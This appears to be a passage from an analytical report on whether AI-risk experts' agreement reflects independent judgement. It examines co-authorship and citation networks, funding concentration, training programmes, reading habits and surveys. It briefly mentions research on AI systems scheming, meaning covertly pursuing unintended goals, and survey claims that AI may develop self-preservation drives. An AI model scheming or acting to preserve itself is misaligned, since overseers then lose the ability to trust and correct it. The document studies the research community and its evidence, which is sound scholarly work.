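Whether 80% is a lot depends on what chance would produce, which can be calculated with a null model. The simplest kind keeps the links as they are and assigns the three safety labels and two ethics labels at random. On average, 40% of the links then join people with the same label. Only the real assignment, out of ten possible ones, reaches 80%, so a result this high would occur by chance one time in ten. Another kind rewires the links at random but keeps each author's number of links the same. It shows how much of a result follows merely from some people having many more co-authors than others.

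The choice of null model can change a conclusion. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of co-authorship in computer science, compared links between people of the same race or gender with a null model that accounted for each person's number of co-authors. White, East Asian and Indian researchers still showed strong racial homophily, but the study did not reproduce earlier findings that men favour male co-authors. Computer scientists may collaborate differently from other academics, or the earlier studies may not have controlled properly for network structure.

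### The gap between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers. They began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 venues for research on machine learning, language processing, or the ethics and safety of AI. They narrowed these to 11,831 using a hand-made list of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to select the papers that were really about either subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two human annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

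Roytburg and Miller called a paper pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. They classified authors the same way, using all of each author's papers combined. They excluded authors with only one paper from the network, which left 4,564. Of these, 27% were pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed.

| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
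|---|---|---|---|
| Links that stay within one field | 83.1% | about 51% (implied by other figures) | not given |
| Safety–ethics paths through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Safety–ethics paths through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% | not given |

Roytburg and Miller take the 83.1% to mean that more than four in five collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That is hard to reconcile with their definitions. A paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could not contain any safety or ethics keywords, yet every paper in the set has at least one. The two groups could therefore never co-author a paper, and homophily among pure authors would be 100% by definition.

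Roytburg and Miller's other figures suggest an explanation. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links go to other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links go to other ethics researchers. For every 100 links within safety, that implies about 36 links between the fields and 77 within ethics. Homophily is then 177 out of 213, or 83.1%, but only if the calculation has no separate category for mixed authors. It probably assigned each mixed author to the field they leaned towards. If so, the figure counts the half of the network who have worked on both subjects as belonging to one field or the other. Roytburg and Miller released their code with the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, so somebody could check this.

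Even on this reading, 83.1% is well above the 51% or so expected if links were random between two fields of similar size. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete separation, the result is about 0.66. Roytburg and Miller found it highly significant against both null models.

But the comparison with shuffled labels exaggerates the gap between safety and ethics, because authors get their labels from the same papers that link them. Suppose each paper's subject were decided by a coin toss, and each author wrote three papers and took the majority label. Two authors with one paper in common would get the same label 62.5% of the time, even though nobody had chosen a co-author by field. A fairer null model would shuffle the papers' subjects and then recompute the authors' labels. The gap would probably survive this test, but it would look smaller.

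The figures for brokers are much closer to chance. The top 1% of authors by number of co-authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite. But the same people lie on 52.9% of the paths when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so two groups picked at random from this network would depend on them nearly as much. Only about five points of the 58% have to do with safety and ethics, and the rest arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors.

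Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors to test how fragile the contact was. After 100 removals, the share of paths through the top 1% fell from 58.0% to zero. They describe this as a faster decline than in the null models, but the share fell to zero in those models too, presumably because everyone in the top 1% had been removed. The share of paths through the top 5% fell more slowly in the real network (from 88.1% to 81.8%) than with shuffled labels (from 86.4% to 77.5%).

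Measured by path length, the gap between safety and ethics researchers is modest. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, against 21.5% with shuffled labels. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so a typical ethics researcher is closer to safety researchers than to others in ethics. Ethics research is thinly connected in general rather than cut off from safety in particular.

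The expected figure of 21.5% is also suspiciously high, since it exceeds the 19.3% average for pairs within the same field. The shuffling probably moved safety and ethics labels onto mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and so more links. If it had moved labels only among the pure authors, the expected figure would have been about 18.6%, and the gap would have been less than two points instead of nearly five. By seven steps, the difference between pairs within a field and pairs across fields is no longer statistically significant.

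None of this separates people who fear human extinction from people who don't. The 114 safety keywords include "existential risk", but also "jailbreaking", "out-of-distribution" and "testing", so someone who studies why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar pictures can count as a safety researcher without an opinion on extinction.

The network also leaves out preprints and forum posts. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they aren't peer-reviewed and many later appear at conferences, so they would be counted twice. But many of the most worried researchers publish mainly as preprints or on forums, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research organisation Apollo Research, complains there that even the fastest conferences take about three months. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked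 safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish at machine-learning conferences. One reason they gave was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

A conference network includes the researchers who worry most about AI mainly when they publish where other computer scientists do. It is therefore likely to miss those who publish elsewhere, and it will tend to make the group look better connected to the rest of computer science than it is. It also misses joint work that companies never release. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process affects which projects people are willing to start.

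### Two hundred papers from the field's own reading lists

A smaller network focuses more closely on the people whose opinions are at issue. Social science doctoral students at Columbia University, including Anna Thieser, hand-picked 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students gave each link from a paper with n authors a weight of 1/√(n − 1), which is 1 for a paper by two people and one third for a paper by ten.

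More than 95% of the authors belong to a single component, so a chain of co-authors connects any two of them. People with more than one affiliation hold much of the component together. They are less than 10% of the authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile as brokers. Most of them moved between universities and companies in mid-career. The students describe AI safety as a "trading zone" in which different kinds of institution exchange knowledge, money and computing power while staying independent.

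The students did not compare these figures with a null model, and the method would produce some of the pattern on its own. Anyone with a single paper in the set scores zero as a broker, because all of their co-authors have direct links to each other. Such people must be the great majority. If less than 10% of authors make up more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile, then fewer than 17% of all authors can be above it, and the rest must tie at the bottom. A researcher also usually needs at least two papers to show two affiliations. So people who write more papers will tend to show more affiliations and also be brokers, even if changing jobs does nothing to connect the field. To rule this out, the students would need to compare people with similar numbers of papers.

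The way they chose the papers matters even more. They began with landmark papers and added others that they found on social media, on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and by searching for prominent researchers' work. They then checked the set against four reading lists: LessWrong's selection of its best posts on AI safety, a Berkeley research centre's recommendations, a Harvard syllabus, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. Searching for a prominent researcher's work finds papers that share an author, so it creates a well-connected network whichever researchers it starts with. The same search among sceptics of AI risk would very likely produce one large component too.

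Readers of the first version raised similar doubts. One suggested adding everything the field's fellowship programmes have published, which would bring the set to 400 or 500 papers. The same reader suspected that the programmes make universities look more important than they are. Universities are more central than the AI companies in the students' network of institutions, but fellows may list the university where they study, and mentors the one where they work. Another reader pointed out that about 5,000 papers cite one paper in the set, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and that these are a very different population from the 200.

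Thieser replied that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and said the team hoped to add a comparison, perhaps with another area of computer science or with research that makes AI more capable. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether AI safety is unusually close-knit. The students promised to publish a revised network but do not appear to have done so yet.

Reading lists are a good way to choose papers if the aim is to learn how closely the authors whom newcomers to the field read have worked together. But a network built from those lists can't show how closely researchers across the whole field have worked together, because it leaves out everyone who isn't on them.

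### The charge against research on scheming

Critics sometimes assert that a group's members are too close without measuring how close they are. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined research on whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. They argue that much of this research relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions and describes AI systems as if they had beliefs and desires. They also say that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers, and that these authors belong to a tight-knit community that expects AI to match or surpass human intelligence soon. They see a constant risk of bias and groupthink.

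Summerfield and colleagues give no count to support the claim about authorship. A count would be easy to produce by listing the papers and counting how many share an author. It would need to be compared with the count for another young, narrow field, since new fields usually have few researchers. Transformer quotes the passage in an article about the field's insularity but adds no count, so the two sources together provide only one piece of evidence.

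A reply from one of the criticised researchers gives some support to the charge. The researcher had worked on four of the papers under discussion and claimed some credit for starting the line of research. The researcher welcomed the criticism, mostly agreed about control conditions, and defended talk of beliefs and desires as the clearest way to describe what the systems do, but did not answer the point about overlapping authors.

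If the charge is right, it should reduce confidence in how researchers interpret their results more than in the results themselves. An author who expects AI systems to scheme may design several experiments that encourage scheming and interpret all the results the same way. Ten papers by the same authors then support that interpretation much less than ten papers by strangers would. It is easier to check how often a system misbehaved in a given experiment. Summerfield and colleagues praise the field for releasing its data and code, which lets outsiders repeat the experiments.

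The test the critics propose also applies to them. *Lessons from a Chimp* lists twelve authors, all with the same employer, the UK AI Security Institute. Their agreement that the evidence is weak should therefore not count as twelve separate judgements, though their shared employer has no bearing on whether their specific criticisms are correct.

### Citation networks

Two researchers can draw on the same work without ever meeting. Citations show this better than co-authorship does, and analysts use them in three ways.

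The simplest citation link is direct citation, in which one paper cites another. It has a direction, because the later author had access to the earlier work, so it is a natural starting point for tracing an argument to its source. Co-citation links two works when later papers cite both. It shows which works readers treat as related, and the link can strengthen for decades as new papers appear. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) used co-citation to identify schools of thought among researchers who study people's trust in AI. It cautions that such methods give no insight into what the articles say, so it also included a close reading of the most cited works.

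Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same works. It is the most useful of the three for measuring shared evidence, because it compares what two authors had in front of them when they wrote. The usual score divides the number of shared references by the square root of the product of the two totals. If one paper has 40 references, another has 30, and they share 12, the score is

12 ÷ √(40 × 30) = 12 ÷ √1200 ≈ 0.35

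A score of 0 means the papers share no references, and a score of 1 means their reference lists are identical. An analyst can compare two people the same way by combining the references from all of each person's papers.

Coupling, like homophily, has to be compared with a null model. If 100 works existed on a subject and both authors chose from them at random, they would share 40 × 30 ÷ 100 = 12 references on average, and 0.35 would be the score expected by chance. With 1,000 works to choose from, they would share about one, and 0.35 would be ten times the expected score. Comparisons between AI safety researchers and researchers in an older field therefore have to allow for how little there was to cite when AI safety was new.

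Also, authors who cite the same work may disagree about it. A sceptic who cites a book on superintelligence to refute it has the same link to that book as an author who agrees with it. Two papers that reach opposite conclusions about the same ten works can have a very high coupling score. To measure shared evidence properly, a researcher would have to read the passages around the citations and record whether each author relied on the work, criticised it or mentioned it in passing.

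Few studies have analysed co-authorship or citation networks among AI risk researchers. Most maps of the field show topics and growth. In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic analysed publication records and found a significant increase in research since 2015. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues grouped papers and forum posts by the similarity of their text and found a fast-growing field with several subfields emerging in parallel. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped which terms occur together in the titles and abstracts of safety papers. Such maps can show that two people write about the same subject, but not that they learned about it from the same source.

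Both teams that built co-authorship networks considered using citations and decided against it. Roytburg and Miller thought citations a noisy and imperfect sign of intellectual influence. Thieser objected that citation counts are hard to compare fairly in a field that moves so fast and where so much work appears in posts and preprints, and that it is often unclear whether a citation expresses approval. These are good reasons for caution, but no published study seems to have measured how far the best-known worried researchers, or the best-known sceptics, cite the same works.

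### Influence and shared error

Neither kind of network can show who persuaded whom. If two co-authors both expect a catastrophe, one may have convinced the other, or they may have decided to work together because they already agreed. Records of what both people thought before their first joint paper and again some years later would help to show whether one had moved towards the other's view or they had agreed from the start. But neither network includes anyone's opinion about the risk from AI, so it is not yet possible to say whether co-authors agree about the risk more often than other researchers do, or why.

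A share of links, such as the 83.1%, also can't replace the error correlation in the formula for the effective number of experts, because it doesn't measure whether people with close ties make the same mistakes. Researchers can test that only in fields where the correct answers eventually become known.

Researchers can also share errors without having any ties to one another, as the history in *Lessons from a Chimp* illustrates. In the 1960s and 1970s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner, David Premack and Francine Patterson ran separate projects to teach language to apes. They used different animals, and Premack used tokens instead of signs. A co-authorship network would probably have shown them as separate teams whose results confirmed one another. But according to Summerfield and colleagues, the whole field relied on striking anecdotes and failed to check how often the same behaviour would occur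 by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had shared the excitement and hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would act as an interpreter. When he went through recordings of Nim's lessons, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

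## How much institutional background, funding, training and reading do they share?

The researchers who taught language to apes made the same mistakes without having co-authors in common. AI risk experts who have never written a paper together may still have worked for the same organisation, received grants from the same funder, taken the same course or read the same books. All four links leave records that an investigator could turn into a score.

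An investigator can measure how far two people share employers and funders by comparing how they divide their time or income. Suppose Ada gets 70% of her research money from a foundation and 30% from a government, while Ben gets 40% from the same foundation and 60% from a company. The foundation is their only common source, and the smaller of its two shares is 40%, so their overlap is 40%. The coupling score for citations works equally well for courses and books, with syllabus items or books read in place of references. Both scores need a chance baseline, as with citations.

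### Institutions and careers

Until the mid-2010s, very few organisations employed people to study the dangers of advanced AI. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events since 2005, includes the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (2005), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which turned to AI risk in 2005), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2013) and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016). Anyone who entered the field early probably worked at one of a handful of institutions or knew people who did.

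The field has many more organisations now, with the dataset recording 24 foundings in 2024 alone, many of them groups of one to five people. But new organisations don't necessarily bring in people with new backgrounds. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI systems, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. That centre's founder, Paul Christiano, came from OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Transformer, which reports these ties, adds that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that METR has hired from Coefficient and other organisations close to effective altruism. Treating all these organisations as separate sources of opinion would overstate the number of independent views.

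Transformer chose these examples to illustrate how close-knit the field is, so we can't tell from them how typical they are. A proper count would start from a list drawn up for another purpose, such as everyone major newspapers quoted on extinction risk in a given year. An investigator could record each person's employers year by year, calculate the overlap for every pair, and do the same for a list of sceptics.

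### Who pays for safety research

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, put Coefficient's grants for work on advanced AI at more than $205 million since January 2024. Coefficient's own figures, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), are much higher. It reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026.

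The primary data are the grant lists on Coefficient's website. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from an online grant-making platform, counts 189 grants in 2025 from Coefficient's AI fund, worth $324.3 million, and 43 from its fund for global catastrophic risks, worth $85.0 million. The lists omit Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient also adds older grants to the lists over time, which may be why Transformer's total was so low.

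| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Coefficient's share of the total | 72% | 54% |
| Chance that two random dollars come from the same funder | 54% | 33% |

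The funders' amounts come from Manifund, and the last two rows are calculated from them. The totals are rough because some money is counted twice, as Coefficient supports organisations that make grants themselves, and some of the money doesn't go to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants at 86%. These problems hardly affect the result for 2025, since Coefficient's share would still be 69% with its narrower figure of $351 million. The expected fall in 2026 is less certain because it depends partly on an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which has not published a list of its AI safety grants. Without that foundation, Coefficient's share would be 62%.

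All of these are shares of philanthropic money, and they leave out most government spending and what AI companies pay their own safety researchers. Governments have become a substantial alternative source, but the available figures don't show that they have overtaken philanthropy. *A genealogy of AI safety* suggests that they did so around 2023. Its dataset has $764 million in itemised grants, of which about $339 million came from governments and $177 million from Coefficient. But the dataset is missing most of Coefficient's recent giving. Coefficient committed $351 million in 2025 alone, which is more than all the government money in the dataset.

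The last row of the table implies that two grant-funded safety researchers picked at random in 2025 would have had the same funder 54% of the time, if each had a single funder and the money were spread evenly among the researchers. It would therefore not be surprising if two prominent worried researchers both had Coefficient grants.

Funders with different names may also have the same donors. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, the fund's original donor, is providing the rest. Both also back Lightcone Commons, a newer fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. Its fifteen evaluators include Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), whose reactions to "Pacing the Frontier" differed greatly. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person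 besides the staff member who investigated it. A few people's errors of judgement can therefore affect a large part of the field.

Money could make experts agree by changing what they think or by determining who can afford to become an expert. Some evidence of the second comes from Coefficient's call for AI governance proposals, as reproduced by Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities. The call tells applicants that familiarity with the perspective behind Coefficient's grants will probably improve their chances. Its suggested readings include *Most Important Century*, a series by Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the organisation. Coefficient also says it expects many strong applicants to disagree significantly with its staff, who disagree among themselves. Comparing the views of successful and rejected applicants would show whether those who doubt Coefficient's perspective do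 worse.

It is harder to tell whether money changes researchers' minds. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. *A genealogy of AI safety* gives little support to the part about grantmakers, since it finds only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, while papers on the subject rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. General grants to training programmes and organisations may have paid for some of this work, and the dataset does not include salaries at Anthropic. Even if funders influence what people study, they may not affect how dangerous those people think AI is.

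The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 offers a better test of whether grants keep people worried about AI. FTX's charitable fund had paid out $18.7 million in named AI safety grants that year, and then the money stopped. If grants do keep people worried, researchers who lost theirs should have become less worried than similar researchers with other funders. The comparison group is essential because OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, which changed many people's views of AI. Old posts, talks and interviews might contain enough dated opinions to attempt this.

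### Training

Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. According to Transformer, MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A small circle of donors close to effective altruism provides much of the funding for MATS and for ARENA, which teaches technical skills for safety research.

Training and funding can be closely connected, as they are at BlueDot Impact, which has trained people in AI safety since 2022. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years and advises newcomers to start with BlueDot. In September 2026 BlueDot also took over Coefficient's grants for people changing careers. Manifund reports that by 1 November BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them that year. BlueDot also introduces founders of new projects to Coefficient and Longview. A newcomer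 can therefore take BlueDot's course, change careers with a BlueDot grant and meet a long-term funder through BlueDot. An investigator who scored the course, the first grant and the later funder as three separate links would count the same path three times.

An investigator would naturally use programmes' lists of former participants to measure shared training. Two people who had the same mentor at the same time should score higher on shared training than two who took the same course years apart. Courses change, so the investigator would also need to compare the syllabuses of different editions.

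Shared training may leave a whole group with the same gaps in knowledge. Transformer reports complaints from natural language processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability don't engage meaningfully with mainstream academic venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods. Common errors of this kind could make agreement misleading. To check for this, an investigator could sample papers by former MATS fellows and by doctoral students elsewhere, and ask specialists how often each group presents a known method as new.

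### Reading

According to Transformer, many of the most prominent safety researchers say the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helped them decide to join the field. These include his essays on existential risk and a Harry Potter fan fiction. Transformer gives no count. Anyone surveying how people entered the field would have to ask what they had read before they became worried, as well as what they now consider important, because people tend to describe their careers in light of their later beliefs.

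Safety researchers also meet and publish on the forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, an author must win significant trust from existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. Another common source is 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser with roots in effective altruism that runs a podcast and a job board. *AI safety undervalues founders* criticises 80,000 Hours for giving researchers and academics more attention than people who start organisations. That criticism concerns professions, but an editor's choice of podcast guests could also spread a particular view of AI risk.

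A reading inventory would measure how much of this material two experts have both read. An investigator would give them a list of works by worried authors, sceptics and AI ethics researchers, with a few invented titles to catch people who exaggerate. The investigator would then calculate each pair's coupling score and compare it with the score expected by chance, as for citations. The baseline should also allow for popularity, because two people who have both read an obscure forum post have more in common than two who have both read a bestseller. For each work, the experts should say when they read it and whether it changed their minds.

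Audience overlap measures the same thing for whole publications. Suppose that out of 1,000 AI researchers, 200 regularly read LessWrong and 150 read the Alignment Forum. If the two habits were unrelated, about 30 people would read both. If 120 do, the overlap is four times the number expected by chance. Companies that estimate web traffic can't pick out experts among a site's visitors, so measuring this overlap would take a survey.

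### A community's shared practices

In a 2024 ethnographic study of AI safety, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that several overlapping communities, drawn together by effective altruism, concern for the long-term future and the study of existential risk, have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to a summary from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the work, they examined four areas: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

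They illustrate the process with an imagined computer science student who joins a student group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates, and decides on a career in AI safety. The student later builds language models at a technology company and reads the community's research in their spare time. An outsider might then see a company engineer with no particular connection to the movement.

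The forecasting site is especially relevant to independence because, if members of the community make forecasts that other members cite as a reason to worry, the community may be treating its own opinion as outside evidence. Ahmed and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They also chose not to study parallel communities such as AI ethics. Their study is good evidence of how opinions could spread through AI safety, but other fields also have career advice, favourite publications and prizes, and without a comparison it can't show whether opinions spread more easily in AI safety than elsewhere.

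Checks by outsiders would limit the damage from shared mistakes. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for such checks in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers in the sample, the share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie also classified the papers alone and has not yet compared them with machine-learning papers on other subjects.

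### Are experts worried because of what they have read?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety and received 111 responses. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Respondents rated how well they knew several technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

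The less familiar respondents were with the term, the more they tended to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Field suggests that some scepticism may therefore come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. In a stronger related result, 15% of those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) thought we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

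A few safety researchers may have produced much of the correlation. Field's percentages for occupation fit a group of 86, which would include only eight safety researchers. Most of them came from the fellowship that paid for the study. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If knowing the term made no difference to people's views within any of these groups, but safety researchers rated their familiarity two points higher than everyone else on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.3, the whole sample would still show a correlation of about −0.17. That is roughly three quarters of what Field found. Repeating the calculation without the safety researchers would show how much of the correlation they account for.

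Other answers in Field's survey also suggest that ignorance is not the main cause of scepticism. Although 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many of them evidently accept the idea without knowing the term well. Academics averaged 3.35 on this statement and people in industry 3.36, close to safety researchers' 3.71. The three groups disagreed far more about how serious the danger is.

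Three things could explain why people who know the safety literature worry more. They may have learned something true from it (learning), it may have convinced them whether or not it is true (persuasion), or they may have read it because they were already worried (a selection effect). On Goldman's condition, agreement through learning is evidence, because these readers would have been less likely to agree if the arguments had been bad. Agreement through pure persuasion adds no evidence beyond the word of whoever wrote the arguments.

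Selection can make a field's experts agree even if they formed their opinions independently. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 computer science students become worried about AI for their own reasons, and all 1,000 go into safety research. Everyone in the field then shares the worry, although 99% of the students did not. Someone who hears only from the researchers will greatly overestimate how often independent thinkers become worried.

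| Explanation | Before they read the literature | After they read it | When they meet a flawed argument for worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | No more worried than others | More worried | They usually reject it |
| Persuasion | No more worried than others | More worried | They accept it about as often as a sound one |
| Selection | Already more worried | Little change | No clear prediction |

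Recording people's views before and after they read the literature would separate selection from the other two explanations. For example, suppose 60 of 100 people who know the literature are worried, compared with 30 of 100 who don't. If 55 of those 60 were worried before they read any of it, selection accounts for 25 people in the 30-person gap, and reading accounts for at most five.

Field recorded views before and after a short reading. Each respondent read one of four passages: a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Worry rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Field thinks people may be defensive about their worldviews.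 The test was also very weak, because only 87 respondents got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the test would have had only about an even chance of detecting a real difference of half a point between two passages. Reading one passage for a few minutes is also a poor test of how months on a course affect people's views.

Training programmes could run a much better test by asking all applicants, including those they reject, to estimate the risk when they apply and again a year later. Applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed should be very similar, so a difference between them a year later would probably come from the programme. MATS rejects enough people to have plenty of near misses. An outside organisation should collect the answers, because applicants may tell a programme what they think it wants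 to hear. People who apply are already interested, so measuring selection fully would also require surveying ordinary computer science students before most of them have encountered the subject.

To separate learning from persuasion, researchers would have to vary the quality of the arguments. They could choose a question whose answer specialists already know, then give some participants a sound argument and others a version with a serious flaw. They could also have half of the participants in a course read the best sceptical work first. If participants end up agreeing with whatever they read last, the course is persuading them rather than teaching them to judge arguments.

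### The same measures for unworried experts

Sceptics of AI risk also have employers, funders, teachers and favourite authors, but there is much less data on what they share. In Field's survey, people in industry (only about 14 of them) agreed most strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated. They were also at least as firm as the safety researchers in rejecting the idea that safety work wastes time, so they don't seem to simply dislike safety research.

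Unworried experts who own shares in AI companies have a financial reason to prefer reassuring conclusions, though worried employees of the same companies may own shares too. An investigator could test whether the money matters by comparing colleagues who have large holdings with colleagues who have none, or by comparing what people said before, during and after their time at a company. Public statements by current staff may be misleading on their own. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that it is much easier to get approval there for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

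Funders of worried experts can also have financial interests. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its ability to pay for safety research depends on the company's success. By contrast, Coefficient's default policy, according to Manifund, is to give its shares in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity so that it has no stake in companies its policy work might affect. An index of financial interests should therefore record company shares, salaries, consulting fees and grants for everyone, whatever their opinion.

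Unworried experts may have more uniform training than worried ones. All of Field's respondents were familiar with machine-learning algorithms, and 98% with logistic regression, a basic statistical method, but a third had at most heard of the alignment problem. Their familiarity with machine learning is partly by design, since Field invited people with experience in it. But the unworried could still share a blind spot from their discipline. Field cites the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach to AI safety, based on existing systems, from a philosophical approach, based on reasoning about the limits of very advanced ones. People with engineering habits may all underestimate the danger if future systems differ greatly from today's, while those with philosophical habits may all exaggerate it if thought experiments turn out to be a poor guide to real systems.

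Unworried experts may also share a premise. Respondents who thought future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that the risks are overstated. Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews, AI as a controllable tool or AI as an uncontrollable agent. But the correlations would look much the same if opinions were spread evenly along a single scale from relaxed to alarmed. Either way, hearing all three reassuring opinions from one sceptic is weaker evidence than hearing three independent reasons.

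A reading inventory for sceptics should record the arguments they use as well as the works they know. Field published four selected objections to the passages, and two respondents compared the reasoning to naive extrapolation of Moore's law, the long-running trend of more transistors on each chip. They may have picked up the comparison from the same critics, or they may have thought of it separately, because a passage about rapid growth in computing power naturally brings it to mind.

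## Do the arguments for AI risk descend from a few founding texts?

Worried experts who give the same reason for their worry may have reached it independently or taken it from one source, as with the two sceptics who both mentioned Moore's law. Records of shared reading show only that two people could have taken an argument from the same source. To find out whether they did, an investigator has to trace the argument back through the people who repeated it.

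### A medical belief that rested on one laboratory

The neurologist Steven Greenberg did this for a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. At least 200 journal articles had stated, as likely or established fact, that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that injures the brain in Alzheimer's disease. For *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Greenberg screened 766 papers and found 242 with statements about this protein or two related molecules. He recorded the 675 citations attached to those statements and noted which papers contained experimental data on the claim. A colleague checked the data he extracted from 17% of the papers.

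Greenberg then ranked the papers by authority, using the kind of calculation search engines use to rank web pages. All of the top ten supported the claim, but only four contained data on it. Those four came from a single laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers contained data that weakened or refuted the claim. In three of the six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

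Of the 214 citations to these ten data papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones. Nobody had rebutted the other six, but most authors didn't cite them, and neither did the laboratory that had written the four supportive papers and two of the six. When Greenberg simulated a network in which authors also cited the critical work available to them, five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

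Authors stated some claims with more certainty as they repeated them. For example, one laboratory had suggested that amyloid might appear early in the disease, and later authors cited this as a finding. Of 37 citations on this point, nine were to papers that did not address timing. Three papers also cited a study as confirmation, although it had found none of the protein in three of its five patients.

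Greenberg's most striking figures should be read with more caution. He counted citation paths, chains in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. Four review articles by one research group lay on 95% of the paths, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random. But in every field, review articles collect and pass on citations, so other reviews would have made a fairer comparison. Paths also multiply much faster than citations. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive paths 777-fold.

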